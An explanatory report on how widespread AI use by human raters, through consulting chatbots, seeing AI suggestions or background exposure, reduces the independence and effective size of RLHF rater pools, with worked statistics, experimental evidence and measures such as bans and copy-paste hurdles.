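# Designing Rater Pools That Keep Human Judgment Independent When AI Use Is Widespread

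## Rater pools, and how AI reaches their judgments

A rater pool is the set of people whose judgments an AI developer combines for one purpose, usually training or testing a language model. The developer, or a staffing firm it hires, pays these raters, also called annotators, labelers, crowdworkers or contractors, to read what a model has written and record which of two answers is better or whether an answer is harmful. Combining their judgments is useful because each comes from a different person. When many raters consult the same few AI systems, or have absorbed opinions from them in daily life, part of each judgment comes from a shared source, and a pool of a thousand people may provide much less evidence than its size suggests.

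### From a click to a trained model

Suppose a friend has painted a bad portrait of a user, and the user asks an AI assistant to write a thank-you note. In one draft, the user says they love the painting, while the other draft thanks the friend for the hours of work without mentioning the result. Choosing between the drafts means taking a moral position on whether an assistant may tell a small lie to spare a friend's feelings.

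A rater reads two drafts and clicks on the one they prefer. That click is a preference label, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes as the core object of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training models on human judgments. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the method into four steps. First, raters compare outputs. The developer then combines the labels where several people judged the same item. Next, the developer uses the combined labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores any possible response. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

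Rater pools vary greatly in size. The evaluation in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) used 46 outside contractors, paid $35 an hour, and three of them graded each comparison. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, and that some were fired for using AI to do their training work.

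A common form of reward model, the Bradley-Terry model, turns scores into predicted choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two drafts, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two notes have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will choose either one. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels, so if two thirds of the raters choose the note with the lie, and nothing else affects the scores, its score settles about 0.69 above the other note's. The reward model then generalises to notes about bad poems and dull dinners that no rater saw. A bias in a few thousand labels can therefore affect a very large number of replies. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model on the labels without a separate reward model, but they depend on the raters just as much.

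Developers also use human labels to evaluate models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on AI-produced labels and used human-verified "gold" labels to choose the best version. If AI opinion has influenced labels of that kind, a model that shares the opinion scores well, and evaluators can't tell why from the score alone.

### Why a pool, and why no answer key

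One careful person could judge the two notes. Coyne distinguishes three reasons for asking many people, and independence matters differently under each. The first is that raters may extend the designers' own judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings, fits this description. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly for agreement with them. If such raters used an AI tool that predicted the designers' verdicts well, it would do little damage.

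Raters may instead provide evidence, either about some fact or about what a community thinks. The usual argument for using many raters is Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the voters err independently. Raters who copy the same opinion don't err independently, so adding more of them doesn't make the majority more reliable. Finally, raters may have a kind of authority because they represent the public, as a jury or a small legislature might. A panel that passes on a chatbot's view of white lies has a weak claim to that authority, even if its members are representative on paper.

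For factual items, a developer can mix in questions with known answers and drop the raters who fail them. The small-lie question has no known answer, because thoughtful people disagree about it and no measurement will settle it. The developer can write "gold" answers, but Coyne points out that these test conformity to the developer. Agreement among raters is also a poor check when the aim is to capture a range of views. The quality-control team in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* could exclude a contractor for low agreement with the others, which is reasonable for people grading documents in their own subject. But if most raters in a pool ask the same chatbot about a moral question, the same rule removes the raters who thought for themselves.

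Moral judgments can also be unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct an answer on the spot from cues in the question. When the researchers filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. So an unaided judgment, one a rater reaches without consulting AI or seeing an AI verdict, is not always a settled conviction. It seems likely that a half-formed view gives way more easily to a fluent suggestion, which would make AI influence strongest and hardest to catch on value questions.

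### Three routes

AI can reach the click on the thank-you note in three ways.

- **Task-time AI use:** the rater pastes both drafts into a chatbot and asks which is better.
- **Shown AI output:** the developer's own interface displays an AI critique ("this draft contains a false statement") before the rater chooses.
- **Background AI exposure:** the rater consults nothing during the task, but has spent two years asking a chatbot how to word awkward messages and now judges such messages much as it would.

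Real pipelines mix these. In the Skywork project, an AI model wrote a list of desired attributes and a guideline for each comparison. Human raters edited and verified the attributes, then used them and the guideline to judge. They could also consult search engines and leading AI assistants, but they were not allowed to rely fully on AI and had to make the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues still count this process as human annotation. A developer who buys or downloads "human" labels may be getting labels made in a similar way.

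Of the ways AI reaches raters' judgments, showing them AI output has the clearest experimental evidence, mostly from questions with right answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports on raters who checked factual claims with an AI assistant. When they saw the assistant's verdict together with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided raters on the items the assistant got wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and brought no significant gain where it was wrong. Researchers could measure these effects only because they knew which answers were wrong. In the small-lie example, which has no known right answer, a developer can't distinguish raters who deferred to the AI from raters who happened to agree with it without also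 knowing what they thought beforehand.

AI reaches raters' judgments most broadly through background exposure. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February 2026 that about four in ten US adults used chatbots to search for information and one in ten used them for emotional support. By May, 65% of US adults had used an AI platform in the past week, up from 52% three months earlier, according to Edison Research figures published by PPC Land (2026). How far this changes what people think is less certain. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) review experiments in which people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant moved toward its position, both in the text and in a later attitude survey. They note that nobody has yet followed people over the long term.

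The measures open to a developer act on different routes:

| Measure | Task-time AI use | Shown AI output | Background AI exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidding or obstructing AI use | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
| Logging AI use | Reveals some of it | No effect | No effect |
| Asking for a judgment before showing AI output | No effect | Keeps it out of the first answer | No effect |
| Recruiting raters with different degrees of AI exposure | May reduce it | No effect | Makes its influence measurable |
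| Tracking the pool's diversity | Registers narrowing, not its cause | Registers narrowing, not its cause | Registers narrowing, not its cause |
| Protected panel working under supervision, without AI | Excludes most of it | Excludes it | No effect, unless the panel consists of light users |

Even a perfectly enforced ban on AI use during the task does not reduce background exposure, because raters keep the opinions they have already picked up from chatbots. But background exposure and task-time use are related. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a study of paid online workers, those who often used ChatGPT in daily life were 18.7% more likely to use it for the task. Recruiting lighter users might therefore lower task-time use as well.

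### The loop from one model to the next

Background exposure also lets each model influence the labels used to train its successor. Suppose most raters in a pool prefer the note with the kind lie. The reward model then scores such lies higher, the language model writes them more readily, and its users get used to such notes and advice. Some of those users later work as raters. The developer counts their labels as new evidence that people approve of small lies, even though part of that approval results from the earlier pool's preference.

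Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model this loop mathematically in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes their own noisy measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, which the AI bases on what the people believed a round earlier. Because the people treat that estimate as an outside source, they count their own earlier beliefs twice. The AI's next estimate reflects this inflated confidence, and the next round inflates it further. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group converges on the truth when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and has zero probability of doing so when it is above 1. With a hundred people, weights just over 0.1 on each side are enough to exceed that threshold.

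The threshold depends on assumptions that hold less strictly in practice. People tend to give each voice less weight as a crowd grows, and outside fact-checking pulls beliefs back toward the truth. The small lie also has no true number, so "converging on a falsehood" has no clear meaning in that case. The double counting still applies, so opinion can become more uniform and more confident without anyone having learned anything new about lying.

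Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year. The trend in variety bent downward at each of three switches to a newer model version. Over the longer term, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed individual heavy users, variety declined on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems right. The study also covers chatbot users' messages, not preference labels, so any effect on those labels remains an inference.

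### How many raters use AI

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early estimate, in June 2023, of how often workers use AI during a task. The researchers paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a dollar each to summarise abstracts from a medical journal. They chose the task because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. A commercial detector had caught only six of their ten AI-generated test summaries, so they trained their own classifier on human summaries from before ChatGPT and 320 summaries written by ChatGPT. It was 99% accurate in testing. Of the 46 summaries the workers submitted, it flagged 21 (46%) as AI-written at an ordinary threshold and 15 (33%) at a strict one. Keystroke logs gave these results some support, because the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers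 had typed without pasting. With so few summaries, the margins of error for the two estimates together span 20% to 61%.

A follow-up a few weeks later on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, estimated the share at 33% to 35% of 161 workers. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of Prolific participants said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. That figure is the share of people who had ever done so, not the share of answers AI wrote. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the roughly 800 participants used AI sometimes and under a tenth used it very often. The most common reason was to get help expressing their thoughts.

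Later figures for AI use depend heavily on the platform workers are recruited from. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted using AI. These checks flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Nobody on Prolific admitted using AI, so self-reports can miss use that simple logging detects. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers said they had seen AI-written answers.

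The lowest estimate covers only surveys completed by a chatbot with no person answering. It comes from a study funded by Prolific and described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The study found signs of this in under 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve suppliers, and in about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Outside researchers cannot check the detection tool. Even if the figures are right, they exclude people who read the question, ask a chatbot and then answer.

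Nearly all of these numbers concern written answers, because the detection methods rely on pasted text and a recognisable style. Preference labels have neither, and AI use on click-only ratings is much less well measured. Xu and Malkin say they do not know whether their participants used AI on the multiple-choice questions. The participants they flagged answered a simple comprehension question correctly 67.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the rest. All three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly, which suggests that many of the flagged participants chose their own answers carelessly. The flagged participants also differed from the others on six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions, which could reflect AI advice or further carelessness. A developer cannot assume that the 8% or the 34% applies to a pool judging thank-you notes, because clicking takes less effort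 than writing a paragraph, so raters have less reason to seek help, but those who do are less likely to be caught.

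## What a pool loses when its raters lean on the same AI

If all 100 raters in a pool pasted every item into the same chatbot and copied its verdict, the developer would pay for 100 labels and get the information in one. Most pools fall somewhere between that case and full independence. A formula from survey statistics roughly estimates where, and under simple assumptions even modest copying loses much of the information that the extra raters would have added.

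### The effective number of raters

Suppose n raters score a thank-you note from 0 to 100 for how acceptable it is and, for now, that a correct score exists. Each rater's score is the correct score plus an error. The errors average zero over many items, and their variance (the average of their squares) is σ². If the errors are independent, the error of the pool's average score has variance σ²/n, so doubling the number of raters halves that variance.

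Let ρ be the correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. The variance of the average is the sum of n individual variances of σ² each, plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different raters, all divided by n². This simplifies to

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of raters is the number of fully independent raters whose average would have the same variance. Setting σ² divided by that number equal to the expression above gives

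effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Statisticians call the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ the design effect. Kish proposed it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). Confidence intervals widen in proportion to its square root, so a design effect of 1.5 makes them about 22.5% wider.

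Suppose each rater in a pool copies the same AI's answer on a random share c of items and judges the rest unaided. Suppose also that raters choose when to copy independently of one another, that their unaided errors are independent, and that the AI's errors are as large as a person's but unrelated to the raters' own. Two raters' errors then coincide only when both copy, which happens on a share c² of items, and are unrelated on all other items, so ρ = c².

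| Share of items copied (c) | ρ | Effective number, 100 raters | Effective number, 1,000 raters | Ceiling for any pool size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 80 | 286 | 400 |
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | 31 | 43 | 44 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

At 30% copying, the design effect for 100 raters is about 9.9, so a developer who assumed independence would report confidence intervals less than a third as wide as they should be. Hiring another 900 raters would add the equivalent of only one independent rater, because the effective number of raters can't rise above 1/ρ.

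Two of the assumptions behind these figures are doubtful, and correcting them would change the figures in opposite directions. Raters probably seek help on the same hard items. If all 100 copied on the same 30% of items, ρ would be 0.30, and the pool would be worth only about 3 independent raters, averaged over all items.

People share errors even without AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors. At 0.1, a pool of 100 unaided raters is worth about 9 independent ones, and copying an AI whose errors are unrelated to theirs on 30% of items reduces that to about 7. This is a much smaller loss than the drop from 100 to 10 when the raters' own errors are independent.

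### Leanings, and the value of knowing who copied

An AI's random errors tend to cancel over many items, since it may score one note too high and the next too low, but a consistent bias doesn't cancel. If the AI's answers differ from the raters' unaided answers by b on average, and raters copy the AI a fraction c of the time, the pool's average shifts by c·b, however many raters it has.

The same arithmetic applies to preference labels. Suppose 55% of raters, judging unaided, prefer the thank-you note with the kind lie, while the AI always picks the honest one. If 30% of raters copy the AI, the honest note's share rises from 45% to 61.5% and becomes the majority. A reward model trained on these labels would score honesty higher, although most raters prefer the lie.

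A chatbot's leaning can also distort comparisons between models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) estimates that a developer needs about 2.63/δ² judgments for a 90% chance of detecting a preference for one model over another, where δ is the winner's margin above an even split. For a model that wins 56% of comparisons, that is about 731 judgments. Suppose people like two models equally, but the chatbot the raters consult picks the newer model's answer 70% of the time. If 30% of judgments are copied from the chatbot, the newer model wins 56% of comparisons. A developer who collects 731 judgments will probably find a statistically significant preference that the raters don't have, and collecting more will strengthen the false result.

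A developer can recover most of the loss by finding out which answers came from an AI. Suppose that 30 of 100 raters always copy the AI and the other 70 never do. If the developer averages all 100 answers without knowing this, the pool is worth about 10 independent raters, much as before, because the AI's single answer gets 30% of the weight. If the developer knows who the 30 are and drops them, the other 70 count in full and the AI's leaning disappears from the average. Finding and dropping only 20 of the 30 still leaves a pool worth about 38 independent raters.

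When every rater copies occasionally, labeling each copied answer has the same effect, because about 70 unaided answers remain on each item. In both cases, the gain depends on the remaining answers representing the same range of people. For example, if the raters who copy are mostly young, dropping them removes young people's views along with the AI's answers.

### Different chatbots, similar mistakes

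Raters who consult AI don't all use the same system, but this variety preserves less independence than it could because different systems' mistakes overlap heavily. Spiro gave 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Part of that figure reflects unpredictable events, since any two forecasters who give an event a 70% chance make the same error when it doesn't happen.

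AI models also tend to make the same errors on questions with definite answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made it worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

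Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Splitting the copying in the 100-rater pool evenly among three chatbots would raise the effective number of raters from 10 to about 12 at Spiro's correlation, or to about 16 at the nine judges' correlation. If the chatbots' errors were independent, it would rise to 25.

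This matters only if people adopt the AI's answers, and Spiro found no clear sign of that among experienced forecasters. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 179 questions were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The community's predictions moved slightly towards the answers that AI models later gave, but movement towards the actual outcomes accounted for the shift.

This is weak evidence about paid raters. The second set of predictions dates from about two months after the release, and the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. The Metaculus community was also far more accurate than any of the three models, so its members had little reason to defer to them.

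### Diversity and collective error

The effective number describes errors over many items. For a single item with a true value, Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem relates the accuracy of a group to the accuracy of its members:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

The collective error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth. The average individual error is the mean squared distance between each answer and the truth, and diversity is the variance of the answers around the group's average. Suppose three raters answer 40, 60 and 80 when the truth is 50. Their average is 60, so the collective error is 100. The individual errors are 100, 100 and 900, or about 367 on average, and the diversity is about 267. The average individual error minus the diversity always equals the collective error, which here is 100.

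If all three raters instead adopt an AI's answer of 60, their average individual error falls from 367 to 100, but the collective error stays at 100. If the AI had answered 52, the collective error would have fallen to 4, and if it had answered 70, the error would have risen to 400. The raters agree perfectly in all three cases, so a developer can't tell from their agreement whether the AI reduced the collective error, increased it or left it unchanged.

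The theorem is an identity that holds for any set of numbers, and it doesn't imply that a developer should maximise diversity. Raters who clicked at random would add diversity, but they would also add individual error.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* that people who received AI advice became more accurate individually, but their choices converged and they contributed less of what they knew that the AI didn't. In simulations based on the experiments, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

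*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes the best-known experiment on the loss of diversity, run years before chatbots. In 12 sessions of 12 people, 144 students in Zurich sat in isolated cubicles and estimated six quantities, such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border and the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. They answered every question five times and earned money for each estimate within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones. Between rounds, they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's previous estimates. Each session used each condition for two questions.

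A few huge guesses distorted the ordinary average. On the question about murders, the first estimates averaged 838, while the true figure was 198. Their geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less weight, was 174. Across all the questions, the geometric mean was closer to the truth than individual first estimates in 77.1% of cases.

When students saw other people's answers, their estimates became much less diverse, but the collective error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an observer had to include about one more person's estimate on each side of the middle to capture it. Yet the students became more confident. Seeing the numbers was enough to cause these effects, since the experimenters offered no arguments and no reward for conformity. A rater who sees a fluent AI explanation is probably under more pressure than those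 students were.

Other experiments have found that influence helps. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed proportions and then saw one another's answers. Their median error fell from 11.9 to 9.8 on a 100-point scale over three rounds. Under the theorem, individuals can improve like this even when the group doesn't, but groups can improve as well.

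In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments (2,885 participants in 99 groups), including the Zurich one. They found that groups tended to become more accurate after people influenced one another when the first estimates had a long tail of very high guesses, and less accurate when the estimates were spread more evenly around their centre.

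Their model explains why. It represents the group's final estimate as

ω × (one member's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the average of all the estimates)

where ω is the extra weight of the influential member. With a long tail, a few wild guesses drag the plain average far from the truth. A randomly chosen member is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers, so giving that person extra weight usually pulls the estimate back. Without such a tail, the extra weight mostly adds one person's error to a good average.

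A pool that copies an AI on a share c of items has nearly the same structure, with the AI as the influential member and c in place of ω. But the favourable case rarely arises in rating work, because a rater who chooses between two drafts or gives a score from 1 to 7 can't guess a thousand times too high. Where answers do have long tails, a developer can use a median or a geometric mean and keep the answers independent.

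Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020) reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical model in *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds*. In the model, a force of strength α pulls each person towards the group's average, and a force of strength β pulls them back to their own first answer. Diversity eventually settles at (β/(α + β))² of its starting value, or a quarter when the two forces are equal. Influence improves the group's estimate only if the group starts far from the truth, and in most other cases it makes the estimate worse.

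### When there is no true answer

A thank-you note that contains a small lie has no correct score to look up, so "error" needs another meaning. One reasonable target is the average judgment that the people the pool represents would reach without AI. A rater's "error" is then how far their opinion differs from that average, and b is the gap between the AI's answers and unaided opinion. The formulas stay the same. A leaning that most people share without AI counted as correlated error in the forecasting example, but here it is part of what the developer wants to measure.

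By this standard, any influence from the AI counts as a loss, even when the AI has the better view. The standard suits a developer who wants to know what a community thinks or who claims that the pool represents the public. It is less suitable when the raters' job is to apply the designers' own policy, because the goal is then to match the designers' judgment.

The spread of opinion matters as well as the average. If unaided raters split evenly between the small lie and honesty, and 30% of the answers come from an AI that always prefers honesty, the labels split 65 to 35 in favor of honesty. The developer may then train the model to be confident about a question that divides people evenly.

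Estimating ρ is also harder without true answers. Accurate raters agree because they are right, and this agreement can look like copying. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which deals with repeated AI judgments, avoids this problem by calculating the design effect separately for correct and incorrect items. Mixing the two groups would make an accurate model's answers seem highly dependent. Moral items can't be separated this way, so a developer needs unaided answers for comparison.

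Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, collected such answers for a task that calls for interpretation. They recruited 410 raters on Prolific, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Raters ticked whichever of 20 labels applied to an excerpt, such as "mistrust or skepticism" or "basing decisions on data". Five people judged each excerpt in each condition, and each person took part in only one condition:

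- A control group saw no suggestions.
- Another group saw a line of text with the labels that GPT-4 had suggested.
- A third group saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI.
- In the last group, the interface had already highlighted the suggested labels.

Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-text condition with suggestions from a different model, Llama 3.1, and again with GPT-4 on conversations from Boston.

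In the control group, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested were also given by at least three of the five raters. When raters saw the suggestions, that share was between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. The share of suggested labels that all five raters gave rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the shift.

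The change was large enough to alter a reader's conclusions about the conversations. Majorities in the control group applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while majorities of the raters who received text suggestions from GPT-4 applied it to 19.

Evaluations of the models changed just as much. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against the raters' majority labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of right labels that it finds. GPT-4 averaged .47 against the control group's labels and .79 against the labels of raters who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both calculations, so the whole gain came from the change in the raters' labels. Llama's score rose from .44 to .79 when raters saw its suggestions instead.

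Raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions showed none of the usual signs of careless work. They took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 without suggestions, though an extra question about the suggestions may explain some of the difference. They reported understanding the task better, and they failed the comprehension checks about as often as the control group. A developer who tracked only speed, confidence and agreement would have concluded that the suggestions were helping.

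The suggestions may have helped in part by drawing attention to themes that hurried raters had missed, and the experiment can't show which set of labels was better. It also used crowdworkers, and people with a closer connection to the conversations might have resisted the suggestions more. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are old models. Current ones would probably make better suggestions, but raters have no obvious reason to follow better suggestions less often.

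### The case for letting AI inform raters

Independence doesn't by itself make a judgment useful. A hundred people can independently overlook the same false sentence in a draft, and their average will be precise but wrong. The 100-rater example also assumed that the AI's errors are as large as a person's, which is often too pessimistic for factual questions. If the variance of the AI's errors is a tenth of a rater's, the pool with 30% copying is worth about 62 independent raters instead of 10. If it is about a thirtieth, copying doesn't make the average less accurate, and if it is smaller still, copying improves the average, provided the AI has no consistent leaning.

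Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) prove in *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks* that influence improves a group's estimate when more accurate members have more weight, up to a point, and that the best weights are proportional to accuracy. A highly accurate AI should therefore have a lot of influence on questions where accuracy has a clear meaning.

The developer can usually get the AI's answer directly, without raters copying it. If the AI's error variance is a thirtieth of a rater's, 100 unaided answers combined with one properly weighted AI answer are as accurate as 130 unaided answers. If the raters instead copy the AI 30% of the time, their 100 answers are about as accurate as 100 unaided ones. Collecting the AI's answer separately also lets the developer decide how much weight it gets. Raters are worth paying mainly for what they can add to the AI's answer,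 and they add nothing when they copy it.

On moral questions the case for AI help is different, because the AI may improve the raters' own thinking. A rater judging the thank-you note might not have considered that the friend could later ask where the painting hangs, or that the friend might have asked for honest criticism. An AI could raise both points in a few seconds. Ghafouri and colleagues found that many raters have only half-formed views on such questions, and a view tested against objections seems a better guide than a first reaction. A developer who always preferred unaided judgments would be treating views as more authentic because they were less informed.

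Whether AI help improves a moral judgment depends on whether the rater is persuaded or defers to the AI. A persuaded rater has accepted a reason, can apply it to other cases, and would give it up if it turned out to be false. Deferring means adopting the verdict because the AI gave it, or because disagreeing seemed risky.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models that risk. In the model, a recommendation gives a person information, but the person also faces an extra penalty for a mistake made by going against it. The paper's examples are judges and doctors, but a rater who fears losing work over disagreements is in a similar position.

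Suppose a rater must decide whether to pass a draft as harmless, and wrongly passing it is as bad as wrongly rejecting it. The rater should pass it if the chance of harm is at most 50%. If the AI flags the draft and the rater then expects a mistaken pass to be penalized twice as heavily as before, the cutoff drops to a third. A rater who still puts the chance of harm at 40% after considering the AI's warning will reject the draft, despite believing it is probably harmless. The label then reflects the rater's fear of the penalty, and the developer doesn't learn what the rater believed. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding recommendations when the algorithm is unsure, which leaves people free to act on what they know.

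In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the raters saw labels without reasons, so no argument persuaded them, though the suggestions may have pointed them to something in the text. A developer who wants AI to inform raters could test whether arguments matter by giving some raters a bare verdict and others the argument behind it. If both groups shift equally far toward the verdict, the argument probably has little effect. The developer can also give raters similar items later without AI to see whether they apply the reason themselves. Including some poor arguments would show whether raters can reject them. This matters because seeing the assistant's reasoning did not protect the raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* from its mistakes.

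Good reasons can persuade raters without making their judgments independent. If an AI gives 100 raters the same argument for the honest note and 70 accept it, the developer learns that the argument is convincing. The developer doesn't learn how many would have found a different argument more convincing, because the raters saw only the one the AI chose. Fügener and colleagues propose personalising AI advice and report that this worked well for both individuals and groups. For moral questions, a developer could adapt the idea by giving different raters arguments from different sides and recording what each rater thought before reading any.

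## Forbidding and obstructing AI use

A developer who wants unaided judgments can ask raters not to use AI, dismiss those who do, make chatbots awkward to use during the task, or have someone watch the raters work. The later measures in this list generally cost more and are harder to get around. Most of the evidence comes from written tasks, so anyone applying it to raters who only click is extrapolating.

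### Requests and hurdles

The most detailed experiment is the prevention trial in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. In July 2023, the researchers, two of whom worked for Prolific, paid 720 people on that platform £10 an hour to summarise a medical abstract in at least 100 words. They randomly assigned the workers to nine conditions, each combining one of three wordings with one of three ways of showing the abstract.

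In the neutral wording, the researchers said that they expected high-quality summaries and would inspect some of them by hand. An indirect request asked workers to use their own words. A direct request told them not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that the researchers would be monitoring. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as text with copying and pasting disabled, or as an image. As in the earlier Mechanical Turk study, the researchers then used a classifier to estimate how many of the summaries came from AI:

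| | Ordinary text | Copy-paste disabled | Text shown as an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 24.1% | 21.5% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.3% | 19.8% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.8% | 15.9% |

A direct request combined with either hurdle cut AI use from 27.6% to about 16%. The margins of error are four to seven percentage points, but in an analysis of all nine conditions, the direct request and both hurdles each had a statistically significant effect in reducing use. The indirect request lowered it by about 2 points, which could be chance.

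The hurdles probably worked by removing the reason to use AI. Workers who admitted using it finished 21.9% faster overall, but the time saving was not significant where a hurdle was in place.

Halving AI use can more than double the number of independent raters a pool is equivalent to. If 100 raters with otherwise independent errors each copy AI answers on a random 27.6% of items, the pool is equivalent to about 12 independent raters. If they copy on 15.9% of items, it is equivalent to about 29.

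The researchers found no significant increase in the variety of summaries when they reduced AI use, even though AI-written summaries resembled one another more than human ones did (45.6% against 27.1% on a similarity measure). The share of AI summaries fell by 12 percentage points, which may have been too small a drop to show up in the average.

Quality fell slightly, with summaries written after a direct request keeping 5.8% fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. The result was similar among summaries classified as human-written. The researchers suspect that workers became wary of reusing the abstract's phrases. A rater who must explain a verdict might likewise avoid a well-organised explanation for fear of sounding like a chatbot.

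A worker who uses AI to write a summary has to get the abstract into the chatbot and a hundred words back out. A rater who uses it for a preference label, such as a choice between two thank-you notes, only has to bring back an "A" or a "B". Disabling pasting therefore does nothing, and the only remaining obstacle is the difficulty of copying the notes out. But a click takes so little time that getting around even a small obstacle may take longer than the chatbot saves.

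The trial took place more than three years ago, before ChatGPT could read images. There is little later evidence on asking people not to use AI. In 2025, Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to agree to answer a survey without AI. The study's checks flagged none of these people and 4 of the 50 who were not asked, but the difference could be due to chance.

AI use may also be rarer than the trial suggests. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with those users' Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with an answer in 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over time, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission. About half of the assisted submissions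 involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, and 55% involved attitudes, preferences or other subjective responses.

At 1% random copying, 100 raters are still worth about 99 independent ones. But the estimate leaves out other AI services, and three quarters of the donors used at least one of those more than once a month. Raters may also be more tempted to use AI on a long project for an AI company than on a series of short academic studies.

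### Contracts and dismissal

Companies that supply raters do more than ask them not to use AI. Mercor, a firm that hires people to train AI models, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. One contractor dismissed from an OpenAI project described using AI for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with "authenticity".

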